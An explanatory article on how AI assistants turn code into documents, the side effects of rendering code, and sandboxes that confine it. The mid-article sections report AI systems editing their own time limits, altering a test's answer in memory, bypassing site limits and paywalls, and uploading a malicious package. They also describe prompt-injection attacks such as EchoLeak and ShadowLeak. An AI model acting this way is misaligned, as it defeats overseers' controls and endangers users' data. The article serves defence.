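# Sandboxed execution and automated repair of AI-generated documents

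## How AI systems turn code into documents

AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can turn a typed request into a finished report, slide deck, spreadsheet or web page. The language model behind the assistant usually writes code, and another program, the *renderer*, turns that code into a viewable document. Renderers include LaTeX engines, web browsers and office suites. The code that the model writes for the renderer is called *rendering code*, and it can be markup or a script that builds a file.

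AI systems have only recently begun making documents by running code, but the practice is already common. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced the feature for some paying customers in September 2025. It described a private computer environment in which the model writes code and runs programs to make the files. Free accounts now have the feature too, according to Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude*. In October 2025, Google's *New LaTeX features in the Gemini app* (2025) announced PDFs made with LaTeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences. Six months later, *You can now easily generate files in Gemini* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced support for Word, Excel and Google Slides files. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude was also gaining collaborative document and presentation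 tools.

### One request, from prompt to file

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A sales manager uploads a small table with one column per region: North 120, South 95, East 110 and West 85. The manager asks for a one-page PDF report with a bar chart of the four regions and a sentence giving the total, 410. (A quarterly sales report from an uploaded table is one of the sample prompts that Anthropic offers its users.)

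The system first gives the model a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what running code can read, change, contact and consume. Claude's sandbox is a container, which is isolated and has its own files. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Code execution tool*, the model can run shell commands there and create, view and edit files.

The model may then read instructions for the type of file it must make. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got Claude to provide its instruction folder and published the contents in *simonw/claude-skills*. The folder held detailed guidance for PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, based on Python libraries already in the container, and dozens of ready-made scripts.

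Next the model writes the rendering code. For the sales report, this is a Python script that opens the table, picks out the four columns, draws a bar for each and adds up the values. It then places the chart and the sentence on a page. The system runs the script and, if it succeeds, a PDF appears in the container.

After the code runs, the system checks the document it produced. In *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI*, Willison (2025) extracted ChatGPT's instructions for PDFs, which told the model to convert the pages to images after every meaningful change, inspect each image, and correct the source until the pages were clean. Willison tried this with a report on the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot. One version had black squares in the heading because the font had no letters with macrons, the bars over the long vowels. The code had still produced a PDF,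 and the problem was visible only in the page image. The model then changed the font and rebuilt the file. The job took just over eleven minutes. Once a document passes its checks, the user can download it.

The sales report script fails before that point because it refers to a column named "Wset" instead of "West". Python can't find the column, so it stops with an error before running the line that saves the page. The script produces no report, even though the manager's data and the rest of the code are fine.

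### Why the model writes code instead of the file

A language model produces text, but most office files are not text. A modern Word, PowerPoint or Excel file is a ZIP archive, which compresses many smaller files into one. Most of these are written in XML, a format that marks up text with tags. A manifest declares the type of each part, and separate relationship files record which part refers to which. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) puts the specification for this standard, *Office Open XML*, at more than 5,000 pages. *Talk to Your Slides* (2025) calls working directly on the XML highly impractical for understanding a whole document, because the files are verbose and the content is scattered across many linked parts. With a software library, the model can write a short command to add a text box, and the library writes the XML and the links.

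Some systems edit the XML of an existing file directly, since this gives finer control over the position of each element. PPTPilot, the slide-editing agent in *PPTArena* (2025), made 66% of its edits through Python code and 34% directly in the XML. Direct editing can fail when a slide's XML is too long. *EditPPT* (2026) examined PPTPilot's failures with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and counted 26 direct-XML tasks that ended without a usable deck. In 25 of them, a slide contained more XML than PPTPilot passes to its model. Text can also disappear when the model writes such a truncated slide back. Long decks can cause failures in PPTPilot's code route too, because it puts a summary of the whole deck into the prompt. On four long decks, that summary was too big for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 19 tasks failed before any edit began.

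Another way to avoid code is to have an image generator produce the page as a picture. Ge, Wang and colleagues, in *AUTOPRESENT*, tried this with two older generators, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 3, and often got attractive slides whose text did not form words. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) still found severe text errors, weaker control and higher cost. Better generators may fix the text, but the page would still be a flat picture, so users could not correct a number in it in PowerPoint.

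Code also helps prevent copying errors in a report with many figures, as long as the script reads them directly from the source. For example, the script can read 120, 95, 110 and 85 from the manager's table and compute the total of 410, so the model never has to retype a number.

### Markup, web pages and scripts

| Route | What the model writes | What renders it | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
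| Markup | LaTeX, Typst or Markdown source | A LaTeX or Typst engine, or a converter such as pandoc | Usually a PDF or a web page |
| Web page | HTML, styling and often JavaScript | A browser | A page, or a PDF made from it |
| Script | A Python or JavaScript program | An interpreter runs the program, which builds the file; an office suite then draws the pages | A Word, PowerPoint or Excel file that the user can edit |

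Markup is text with formatting instructions mixed in. Typst is a newer alternative to LaTeX, and Markdown is a much simpler notation that uses, for example, asterisks for emphasis. One missing brace can stop LaTeX from producing a document. For *TeXFix-Bench*, a benchmark for repairing broken document sources, Venkateshmurthy (2026) collected 168 real LaTeX crashes, most of them from a help forum. The most common cause, at 18.5%, was an unrecognised command. By contrast, the benchmark's toolkit can damage a Markdown file in eight ways, all of which Venkateshmurthy classes as faults that may still allow conversion. A damaged Markdown report therefore tends to come out as a page with a mistake on it, which is harder to notice than a failed conversion.

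A web page gives the model the most freedom over appearance, and JavaScript in the page can draw the chart when a browser opens it. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation*, from Peking University and Alibaba, compared HTML slides with slides built by Python scripts, using a Gemini model as the grader. On PresentBench, a set of presentation tasks, Qwen-3.6-27B scored 70.45 with HTML and 59.56 with Python when each slide had its own file. The gap was less than one point for a related model, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 64.93 with HTML and 64.10 with Python. HTML did better on layout, colour and mathematics, partly because python-pptx, the usual Python library for PowerPoint, cannot typeset formulas. Using one file per slide also made errors easier to locate, while putting the whole deck in one file produced blank pages more often.

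These scores don't measure how easily the slides can be edited, which many users care about. The test turned the HTML slides into PDFs by taking browser screenshots, and the grader saw only PDFs. Someone who needs to change a slide later may prefer the plainer deck that opens in PowerPoint.

The script route produces that editable deck but requires longer code. In tests by Ge and colleagues, python-pptx programs for a single slide averaged 170 lines. A helper library with simple commands, such as one for adding a title, cut the average to 13. With the library, the share of slides for which GPT-4o produced a working program rose from 50.3% to 87.7% when the model worked from detailed written instructions without supplied images. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The library also gave the model ready commands for finding and generating images, so shorter code may not explain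 all of the improvement. Still, a model that writes less code has fewer chances to make mistakes, and newer systems build on the same idea. *SeaSlides* (Fang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) applies it to HTML and Typst, with the model filling in reusable components while templates control the layout and styling.

### Why markup can be a program

A LaTeX file looks like an essay with some punctuation added, but it is a program, like a Python script, and rendering it is less safe than opening a text file. TeX, the language underneath LaTeX, lets an author define new commands out of existing ones, with conditions and repetition. This makes it Turing-complete, which means that it can express any computation an ordinary programming language can. It can also read and write files. *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?*, by Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla, demonstrates the danger with a TeX virus that spreads from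 one document to another.

Other document formats can also include code. Typst has functions and packages, and HTML can contain JavaScript. Plain Markdown is the closest to inert text, but R Markdown and Quarto, two systems for data reports, mix Markdown with code that runs when the author builds the document. Rendering a model's LaTeX source therefore means running a program that the model wrote. The program may never finish, for instance because a command calls itself endlessly. Venkateshmurthy stopped every compilation after 30 seconds.

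### Rendering, content and side effects

A generated document needs separate tests for whether it renders, whether it contains what it should, and whether producing it had any other effects, because it can pass any two of these tests and fail the third.

A *render check* determines whether a document counts as rendered. It may test only whether the engine finished without an error, or it may include inspecting the page images, as in ChatGPT's instructions. The sales report fails even the simplest version. Such a failure usually starts a *repair loop*, a cycle of running the code, reading the error and editing the code that repeats until the code passes or the loop reaches a limit. In the published version of *Talk to Your Slides*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop for slide editing, in which the model receives its own failed code and the error message.

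The error message for the sales report points to "Wset", and changing that word to "West" is a *minimal repair*, an edit that removes the fault and leaves the rest of the source unchanged. But a loop that relies only on the render check will accept any version that renders. If the model changes the script to skip columns it cannot find, the report renders with three bars and a total of 325, because the script adds up only what it charts. This is *error masking*, a repair that removes the sign of a fault but not the fault itself. If the model instead corrects the spelling but also rewrites the whole script, typing in the figures by hand and entering East as 101, the chart has four bars again and the total is 401. This is a *content change*, an alteration during repair to text, numbers or citations that were not part of the fault.

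Neither page looks broken, so catching these errors takes a *content check*, which tests whether the document still contains what it should, separately from whether it renders. Here, the check could compare the bars and the total with the uploaded table. In an extreme case that Venkateshmurthy raises, a stub with almost nothing left of the original document can still compile.

Checks also make *rollback* possible, which means returning to the last version that passed every check when a new edit fails one. For example, if the manager approves the correct report and then asks for different colours, but the edit drops a bar, the system can restore the approved version and try the colours again.

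*AgentSWE* (2026) includes a design brief for software that converts documents into editable slides. The brief calls for separate checks that the file's internal structure is valid, that claims and quantities agree with the source, and that every rendered slide is legible. These checks cover only the finished deck, so they would not reveal a *side effect*, which is anything the rendering code does besides producing the document, such as reading other files, contacting a server or starting a program. Some side effects are part of the job, such as downloading a charting package. But a script could also produce a correct sales report that passes the render and content checks, while sending the sales data to a stranger's server.

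## What rendering code can do besides producing a page

Renderers allow side effects because ordinary documents need them. A long report may load its chapters from separate files, and a web page may load its fonts from a server. Harmful code can use the same features. The table lists the features that permit each kind of side effect and a normal reason to use them.

| Side effect | Features that permit it | Normal use |
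|---|---|---|
| Reading files | LaTeX's commands for including other files | Keeping chapters in separate files |
| Writing or deleting files | LaTeX's file-writing command; Python's file functions | Saving a table of contents between runs |
| Starting programs | LaTeX's shell escape; Python's system calls | Converting a picture to another format |
| Contacting servers | Remote images, fonts and scripts in HTML | Showing a map or a company's own font |
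| Installing packages | Typst's automatic downloads; Python's installer, pip | Adding a chart library |
| Using up time, memory or disk | Loops in TeX, JavaScript or Python | Building a table row by row |

Unless something confines it, rendering code can do whatever the account running the renderer can do. On a laptop, that usually includes opening the owner's files, and on a web service it may include opening the service's own files.

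### Reading and writing files

Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2010 that TeX's default settings let a LaTeX document open files anywhere on the computer, read them line by line and typeset their contents as ordinary text. This matters little when people compile their own documents, since they can already read their own files. But when a website compiles a stranger's LaTeX and sends back the PDF, that PDF can contain the server's private files, so the document can leak them without using any network command.

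Researchers tested attacks on 13 websites that render TeX, trying to read only harmless files such as the one that holds a machine's name. Most of the attacks worked. Many of the sites tried to filter out dangerous commands, but the same command can be written in many ways in TeX, and the filters missed most of them. Only two sites blocked every attempt to read a file. MathTran used a rebuilt version of TeX that had only typesetting commands, and ScribTeX confined the renderer.

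Unix versions of TeX usually let a document write files only inside the folder where it was being compiled. MiKTeX, then the most common version for Windows, had no such limit, and the TeX virus relied on this. When someone compiled an infected document, it saved a script that Windows XP would run at the next login. The script then looked for other LaTeX documents and added the virus to each one. The TeX part of the virus was 21 lines long. TeX has no built-in command for deleting a file, but a document can destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

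Windows XP is now obsolete, and several of the website operators tightened their rules or shut their services down after hearing from the researchers. The underlying problem is harder to fix because the attacks used TeX's intended features rather than a bug, and removing those features would also break ordinary documents.

### Shell escape

*Shell escape* is a setting that lets a LaTeX document start other programs. During compilation, the engine passes commands in the document to the operating system. LaTeX's required distribution includes a common interface for these commands, according to the *shellesc* page on CTAN, the main public archive of TeX software.

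Some ordinary packages have needed shell escape because other programs do certain jobs better than TeX, or do jobs that TeX can't. The TeX FAQ gives the example of epstopdf, which runs a converter on pictures in the older EPS format so that the engine can place them in a PDF. The package issues the command automatically, so an author may not realise that the document starts another program. Other packages call gnuplot to draw graphs or Pygments to colour computer code.

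According to the FAQ, LaTeX code from the internet could contain a hidden command that deletes everything on the hard disk. TeX Live and MiKTeX, the two main collections of TeX software, therefore turned full shell escape off by default, and users have to enable it when they start the engine.

*Restricted shell escape* lets a document start only the programs on an approved list. TeX Live's developers planned to turn it on by default in 2009. *Security issues for restricted shell escape* (Oberdiek, 2009) reproduces the draft settings file, which lists about 25 programs. According to a comment in the file, full access is "obviously insecure" and restricted access is "not fully secure either", but useful enough to enable for almost every engine.

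A month later, Oberdiek (2009) objected in *epstopdf.sty 2008 vs 2009* that the list still left too many holes. Some approved programs could start programs that were not on the list, so a document could get full access in two steps. The developers withdrew the mode from that year's release. *Status of restricted \write18 and epstopdf conversion* (Taylor, 2009) quotes Manuel Pégourié-Gonnard as saying that the plan had always been to allow "only a few carefully checked commands".

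Restricted mode later returned. In *texosquery and shell escape*, Gregorio (2017) posted a log from TeX Live 2017 that shows it switched on although the user had not asked for it. *Arbitrary code execution in TeX distributions* describes another flaw (CVE-2016-10243) that let a manipulated TeX file run an attacker's code in TeX Live and MiKTeX. Any unsafe program on restricted mode's list makes the mode itself unsafe.

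If a model writes LaTeX that needs a program outside the list, the document may fail to compile. Turning on full shell escape can fix the error, but it also lets everything else in the document start programs. Python has no such setting, and a script can normally start any program its account can run.

### Servers, packages and resources

TeX has no command for contacting a server, so a LaTeX document usually needs shell escape to contact one, but browsers fetch remote images, fonts and scripts automatically. When a service uses a browser to turn a model's HTML into a PDF, the requests come from the service's machine, which may be able to reach internal systems that outsiders cannot.

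Typst downloads a published package the first time a document imports it, and a Python script can download packages by calling pip. A Python package can then do anything the script can do. Typst packages can do much less, because the language has no way to start programs.

One badly written loop is enough to exhaust a machine. A loop in a TeX document can tie up the processor and, as Checkoway and colleagues noted, keep producing pages until the disk is full.

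### Mistakes and shortcuts by the model

The model often has more access than rendering requires, because it also has to fix failed builds. *DeepSlide* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a slide generator whose compilation agent can read and write files and run code while it debugs, inside a container. Such an agent can cause side effects even if the finished source has none.

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, is an early example of what can go wrong. The system used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, plot the results and write a paper about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on the system, reported several changes to its scripts that nobody had asked for:

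- In one run, the experiment script started a new copy of itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in.
- In another, the script saved a snapshot of the network it was training after every update, taking up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

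It also occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers did not recognise. Nobody had attacked the system. The researchers wrote that the software had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommended containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to an academic search engine. But the same freedom also helped when they forgot to create a results folder for one set of experiments. In every run that produced a paper, the system found and fixed the omission.

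*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes the developers' later account. In one case, the model edited the code to raise its time limit from two hours to four. The developers now say that the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 description. Whatever the setup was, the model could edit the code that contained the limit. The developers consider such attempts easy to spot and patch for now. Later versions continued the effort to automate research from idea to manuscript, and a workshop accepted one of the system's papers after peer review.

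The same collection quotes Alex Novikov on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the test easier to pass. A render check could have the same weakness if the rendering code can alter the check or its result.

Recent models have also taken unplanned actions on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites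 of US federal, state and local agencies.

Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The last two groups are the most relevant to documents, because an agent gathering figures for a report will regularly run into paywalls and blocked pages.

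### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack that puts instructions into the text a model reads. It works because a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any source material together, and may follow instructions in any of them. An attacker who can use the chat can type the instructions directly. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, email or file that the model later reads while handling someone else's request.

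Indirect injection is the greater worry for document generation, because reports often draw on material that the user did not write. Suppose the sales manager also uploads a supplier's price list that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to copy another file into the report's appendix. The model can read the instruction even though the manager cannot see it. If the model follows it, the model's code will read the other file and render the report without an error.

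An attacker also needs a way to get the data out. A tool that fetches web pages can provide one, because the address the model requests can contain private information. To prevent this, Anthropic allowed Claude's fetching tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found that the tool could also follow links embedded in web pages. An attacker who controlled a page could therefore offer the model a choice of addresses, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

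### Compromised packages

A package can cause harm even when the model makes no mistake and the source material is clean. Checkoway and colleagues warned in 2010 that most LaTeX users never read the packages they install. An attacker could alter a popular package or upload a new one that looked like a conference's official template. Shared bibliography files could also carry commands, and people often download files with hundreds of entries they never look at.

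Python packages carry the same risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which pip installs Python software, during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test was presented to the model as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. Any program that installed the package could have run its code, including a script meant only to draw a chart.

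### When the reader opens the file

A document can also have effects after it leaves the sandbox. *Active content* is anything in a file that acts when someone opens it, such as JavaScript in a web page or a macro (a small program stored in an office file). It runs on the reader's computer with the reader's permissions, so limits on the machine that made the file no longer help.

*Office Document Security and Privacy* studied what malicious Word, Excel, PowerPoint and LibreOffice-style files can do using only the formats' legitimate features. It found five kinds of harm: overloading the computer, tracking how people use the document, leaking personal data, changing data on the machine and running code. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice were both vulnerable to all five. Page images do not show macros or tracking links, so a deck that looks perfect can still contain them.

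A remote image can leak information even when the file contains no program. The file gives the image's address, and the reader's software requests the image from a server when it shows the page. The server's owner then learns that someone has opened the document, along with any data in the address, such as a customer's name or a sales total.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker use this kind of request to steal confidential information from an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack, which researchers at the security firm Aim Security developed. The attacker sends an email that looks like normal business text but contains instructions for Copilot. When the worker later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It then follows the instructions by adding an image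 to its answer and putting confidential information in the image's address. The worker's software requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The worker does not have to click anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

Copilot wrote the answer in Markdown, which has no commands for reading files or starting programs. The attack only needed the Markdown to name an image, which the software displaying the answer then requested. Microsoft had three relevant defences: a filter for hostile instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of sites from which images could load. The attack got past all three, and it got around the list of sites by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

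The researchers reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, a month before the public announcement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. There had also been similar findings before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024. The attack also began with a hostile email and hid private data in a link, but it worked only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click by using an automatic image request.

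A related attack, ShadowLeak, sent the data out earlier, while the agent was still working. It targeted users who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have no record of it.

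## How a sandbox confines the rendering step

A service usually can't remove a renderer's risky features without breaking ordinary documents, but it can run the renderer in a sandbox that leaves it little to read, damage or contact. The sandbox applies the same limits to all rendering code, so nobody has to work out in advance which code is hostile or badly written.

### One compile in a disposable sandbox

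Suppose the script for the sales report is ready to run. A service with strict rules could handle it like this:

1. The service creates a new sandbox from an *image*, a stored set of files that already includes Python, a charting library and fonts.
2. It puts the manager's table in the sandbox as a read-only file, which the script can open but not change. It adds no other private files.
3. It creates an empty working folder, the only place where the script can write.
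4. It gives the sandbox no network connection and no *credentials*, such as passwords and access keys.
5. It starts the script with limits on time, memory, disk space and the number of processes, and stops the script if it reaches one.
6. When the script ends, the service copies out the PDF and the error log, then destroys everything else.

Each rule stops particular side effects and leaves others possible.

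| Rule | What it stops | What the code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the files the job needs | Reading the service's files or another user's | Read everything in the sandbox |
| Make inputs read-only | Changing or deleting the source data | Misstate the data in the report |
| Start with an empty folder | Using or damaging files from another job | Fill the folder up to the disk limit |
| Give no network access | Sending data out, reaching internal systems, downloading packages | Hide data in the finished document |
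| Give no credentials | Acting through the service's accounts | Use a password that someone left in an input file |
| Limit time, memory, disk and processes | Endless loops and runaway copies of a program | Use the full allowance |
| Copy out only the named file | Passing extra files to the user | Put anything inside the named file |
| Destroy the sandbox | Leaving changes or programs behind | Nothing, once the job has ended |

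The sandbox's rules do not stop a document from starting another program. A LaTeX file with full shell escape can still run a picture converter, but the converter is under the same limits as the LaTeX engine. The TeX virus would have had trouble spreading, because it needed a later login to run its script and a disposable sandbox has no later logins.

The service has to enforce the limits from outside the sandbox. The AI Scientist could extend its own time limit because the limit was in code that the model could edit. For the same reason, the surrounding system, not the model, should decide what runs in the sandbox. OpenAI says that in its service for developers, the model proposes commands and the platform runs them in an isolated environment.

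### A LaTeX compile at Overleaf

Overleaf, a widely used LaTeX editor, follows most of these rules in Server Pro, a version that organisations run on their own machines. According to Overleaf's *Sandboxed Compiles*, each compile runs in a separate container with limited powers and no access to the host's network. No other user or project shares that container.

Overleaf's *Microservices* describes how the service runs a full compile. The service clears the project's folder, writes in the current text and pictures, and starts a container with the chosen version of TeX Live. It records up to 2 MB of messages from the engine, so a document that prints messages endlessly cannot fill the service's memory. It then copies the output files to a new folder, and the user's browser downloads the PDF and the log. If the compile fails or times out, the service deletes the stored working files because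 they may be incomplete or corrupted.

After a successful compile, Overleaf reuses the folder for the next one and writes in only the text that has changed, which is faster but less clean than starting with a new folder. After a failed compile, the next one starts from a clean folder. Overleaf also keeps the stopped container for 24 hours before removing it.

Without sandboxed compiles, Overleaf runs all users' documents inside its main container. A document can then read and write that container's files, use its network connection and read its environment variables, which often include passwords. The free Community Edition has no sandboxed compiles, and Overleaf recommends it only where the operator trusts every user. That edition also turns shell escape off by default, because all its compiles share one container.

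### Sandboxes for AI models

The container that Anthropic offers developers has one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet access. The model can't download packages there, so Anthropic installs common ones in advance, including libraries for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files. Every shell command gets a new, empty output folder, and the service returns only the files at the top level of that folder. If the sales script saves its PDF somewhere else, the manager receives nothing, even though the script worked. The PDF stays in the container, so a later command can copy it into its own output folder.

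OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes an environment with 1 GB of memory by default and up to 64 GB on request. The environment expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then discards its data. Outbound network access is off by default in OpenAI's hosted containers. To turn it on, an administrator must first approve a list of sites, and the developer's request must then name the sites the job needs. OpenAI rejects any request that names a site outside the approved list.

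Some jobs need a password, for instance to fetch figures from a company database. Code in the sandbox can read ordinary environment variables, so OpenAI tells developers to store secrets in a vault that keeps the real values outside the sandbox.

Both companies let developers reuse a container across requests. Anthropic starts a new one for each request by default, but a developer can return to an earlier container for up to 30 days. Reuse helps when a user wants to change the colours in a finished report, since the script and data are still there. But leftover files can also cause errors. A failed attempt at the sales report might leave behind a picture of a three-bar chart, which a later version of the script could place on the page.

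Fu, Song and Gao (2026), in *NetAgent*, avoid leftovers by using a fresh sandbox for every step. Their system analyses network traffic, but its model also writes Python code for another program to run. Each sandbox has three zones:

- The input zone holds the original data and is read-only.
- The compute zone is private working space, which the system destroys after the step.
- The output zone holds the results that the system keeps, and only code in the compute zone can write to it.

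If a step fails, NetAgent runs the corrected code in another fresh sandbox with the same inputs. Fu and colleagues present this mainly as a way to make long analyses reliable, because a failed step can't leave half-finished files or variables for the next one. The same design would also keep the old chart out of the sales report.

### Scanning code before it runs

The simplest protection is to search the code for dangerous operations and refuse to run it if any appear. *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scan like this for a model that answers questions about pictures by writing short Python programs to crop, rotate or sharpen them. The list of forbidden operations includes *remove*, *unlink*, *move* and *rename*, all of which can delete or displace files. If the scan finds one, the sandbox skips the code and returns an error.

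Thyme also stops any program after ten seconds, a limit the researchers chose from experience. That is plenty of time to crop a picture but may be too short to render a long document.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar scan with stronger confinement. It also works on pictures, and its code has read-only access to the original image. The sandbox redirects all file reads and writes to a controlled workspace, so the code cannot affect files elsewhere. A strict time limit keeps a faulty program from holding up the model's training.

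NetAgent's scan lets code import only Python's standard library and 20 approved analysis libraries. The system also rejects arbitrary file access and *eval*, a command that runs text as code. It then has the model rewrite the rejected code before anything runs.

A scan catches only the operations on its list, so a scan for the four that Zhang and colleagues name would not stop a script from overwriting a file, reading a private one or contacting a server. The filters on the TeX websites that Checkoway and colleagues tested had the same weakness. A list of permitted libraries is safer because it blocks anything its author did not think of. But Python's standard library can start programs and open network connections, so NetAgent still depends on its other checks.

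Scans can also block harmless code. For example, a script that renames its own temporary chart file would break Thyme's rule. Scanning is therefore most useful as a first layer that catches obvious problems early and gives the model a clear error to work from. OpenAI advises developers to block or allow specific shell commands where they can, sandbox every command, and keep a log.

### Restrictions, containers and virtual machines

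Stronger methods control what happens while the code runs. Most of them rely on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file, start another program or send data only by making a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which can deny it.

The methods differ mainly in what stands between the code and the host machine, and therefore in what the operator has to trust.

| Method | How it confines the code | What the operator has to trust |
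|---|---|---|
| Code scan | Rejects code that breaks a list of rules | The list and the scanner |
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel refuses certain files, system calls or amounts of memory | The host's kernel and the settings |
| Container | The code sees only its own files, processes and network | The host's kernel and the container's settings |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program handles most system calls | That program, and the part of the host's kernel it uses |
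| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | The code runs on its own kernel in a small virtual machine | The virtual machine software and the processor |
| WebAssembly | The code can call only the functions it receives from the host program | The WebAssembly runtime and those functions |
| Sandboxed frame with a content security policy | The browser limits what a page can reach and load | The browser and the policy |

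*Operating-system restrictions* can be as simple as running the renderer under an account that cannot open private files. Linux can also block chosen system calls and cap a program's memory and processor time. These restrictions add little delay because no second operating system has to start. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox that limits which folders and network hosts the agent can reach. Commands within those limits can run without the user's approval, and an attempt to go beyond them triggers a notification.

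A *container* combines several restrictions so that the code inside it appears to have its own small computer. It starts quickly, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so their separation depends on it. The service that creates the containers also needs special privileges. For example, Overleaf's main container can start new containers on the host, so the operator has to trust it more than the containers that compile users' documents.

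gVisor, developed by Google, puts another layer between the code and the host's kernel. It is a *user-space kernel*, a program that does much of a kernel's work but runs with fewer powers. It handles most of the code's system calls itself, so the code has much less direct contact with the real kernel. The extra layer slows each call down. A LaTeX document that loads many small package files may therefore lose more speed than a script that spends most of its time on arithmetic.

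A *virtual machine* gives the code its own kernel. Traditional virtual machines imitate a whole computer and can be slow to start. Firecracker, developed by Amazon, creates *microVMs*, which leave out most of the imitated hardware and can start in a fraction of a second. Each microVM still needs memory for its own kernel, so it usually uses more memory than a plain container.

Product names don't reliably show which method a service uses. OpenAI calls its environment a container but describes it as a "fully sandboxed virtual machine". Anthropic describes a Linux-based container with full isolation from the host and other containers, a description that could fit several designs.

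Developers pay little for this isolation. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours of code execution a month, then charges five cents an hour for each container, with a five-minute minimum. A rendering job of five minutes or less costs less than half a cent, excluding the charge for the model.

### Renderers with built-in limits

Some renderers restrict what a document can do, which leaves less for the outer sandbox to block. By default, a Typst document can open only files in its main source file's folder and subfolders. According to Typst's *path*, trying to open a file outside this *project root* produces an error. Each imported package has its own root and can open a file from the user's project only if the user's document passes that file to it.

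The Typst developers describe the other limits in a security statement registered with IANA (2025), which keeps the internet's official list of file types. Typst code has read-only access to files and needs the user's permission to use the network, except to reach trusted locations such as Typst's package registry. But the developers warn that a document can still use large amounts of memory and processing time, so a service that compiles strangers' Typst files needs its own limits on both.

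Typst also accepts plugins written in other programming languages and confines them with *WebAssembly*, a compact code format that browsers and other programs can run. A WebAssembly module has its own memory, has no direct access to files or the network, and can call only the functions that the host program supplies. Typst's *plugin* explains that a plugin can exchange data with the document but cannot read files or print messages.

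Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, has a version that runs entirely in WebAssembly. The ordinary version has a sandbox option, but the manual warns that it covers only the parts that read the source format and write the target format. To make a PDF, Pandoc often hands the document to a separate program, and the manual advises anyone who does this with untrusted input to examine that program carefully. An operator who turns on the sandbox option could wrongly assume that it protects the whole conversion.

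### Confining a web page

A service that turns a model's HTML into a PDF or picture can switch off many of the browser's features. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) did this in *Mine, Sample, Render*, a study of how varied AI-generated web designs are. They collected 6,000 pages from GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and used two layers of protection.

The first layer scanned the HTML and rejected scripts and *event handlers*, which are pieces of code that run when, for example, a reader clicks something. Pages could use pictures the researchers supplied or drawings contained in the page itself, but could not load anything from outside. The researchers gave Kimi an extra instruction banning even harmless-looking handlers in forms.

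The second layer was the browser, a version of Chromium controlled by software. The researchers turned off JavaScript and *service workers*, which are scripts that can keep running in the background after a page closes. They blocked all outside web requests, which also keeps a page from reaching the service's internal systems.

These settings suit pages that don't need to be interactive. If the sales report used JavaScript to draw its bar chart, the scan would reject it, and the model would have to draw the bars as a fixed picture. The researchers also rejected pages with fewer than 100 characters of visible text or with any broken images. They say these checks establish "basic renderability, not content fidelity or usability".

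Many assistants also show a generated page inside their own website, where users may want the buttons and charts to work. The website can put the page in a *sandboxed frame*, an embedded window that has few permissions until the website grants more. Mantis, a platform hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, uses such frames for extension panels. It lets the panels run scripts but makes the browser treat them as part of a different website, so their code can't read the surrounding page's cookies, stored data or contents. With the same settings, a generated report could draw its chart but couldn't read the manager's login details.

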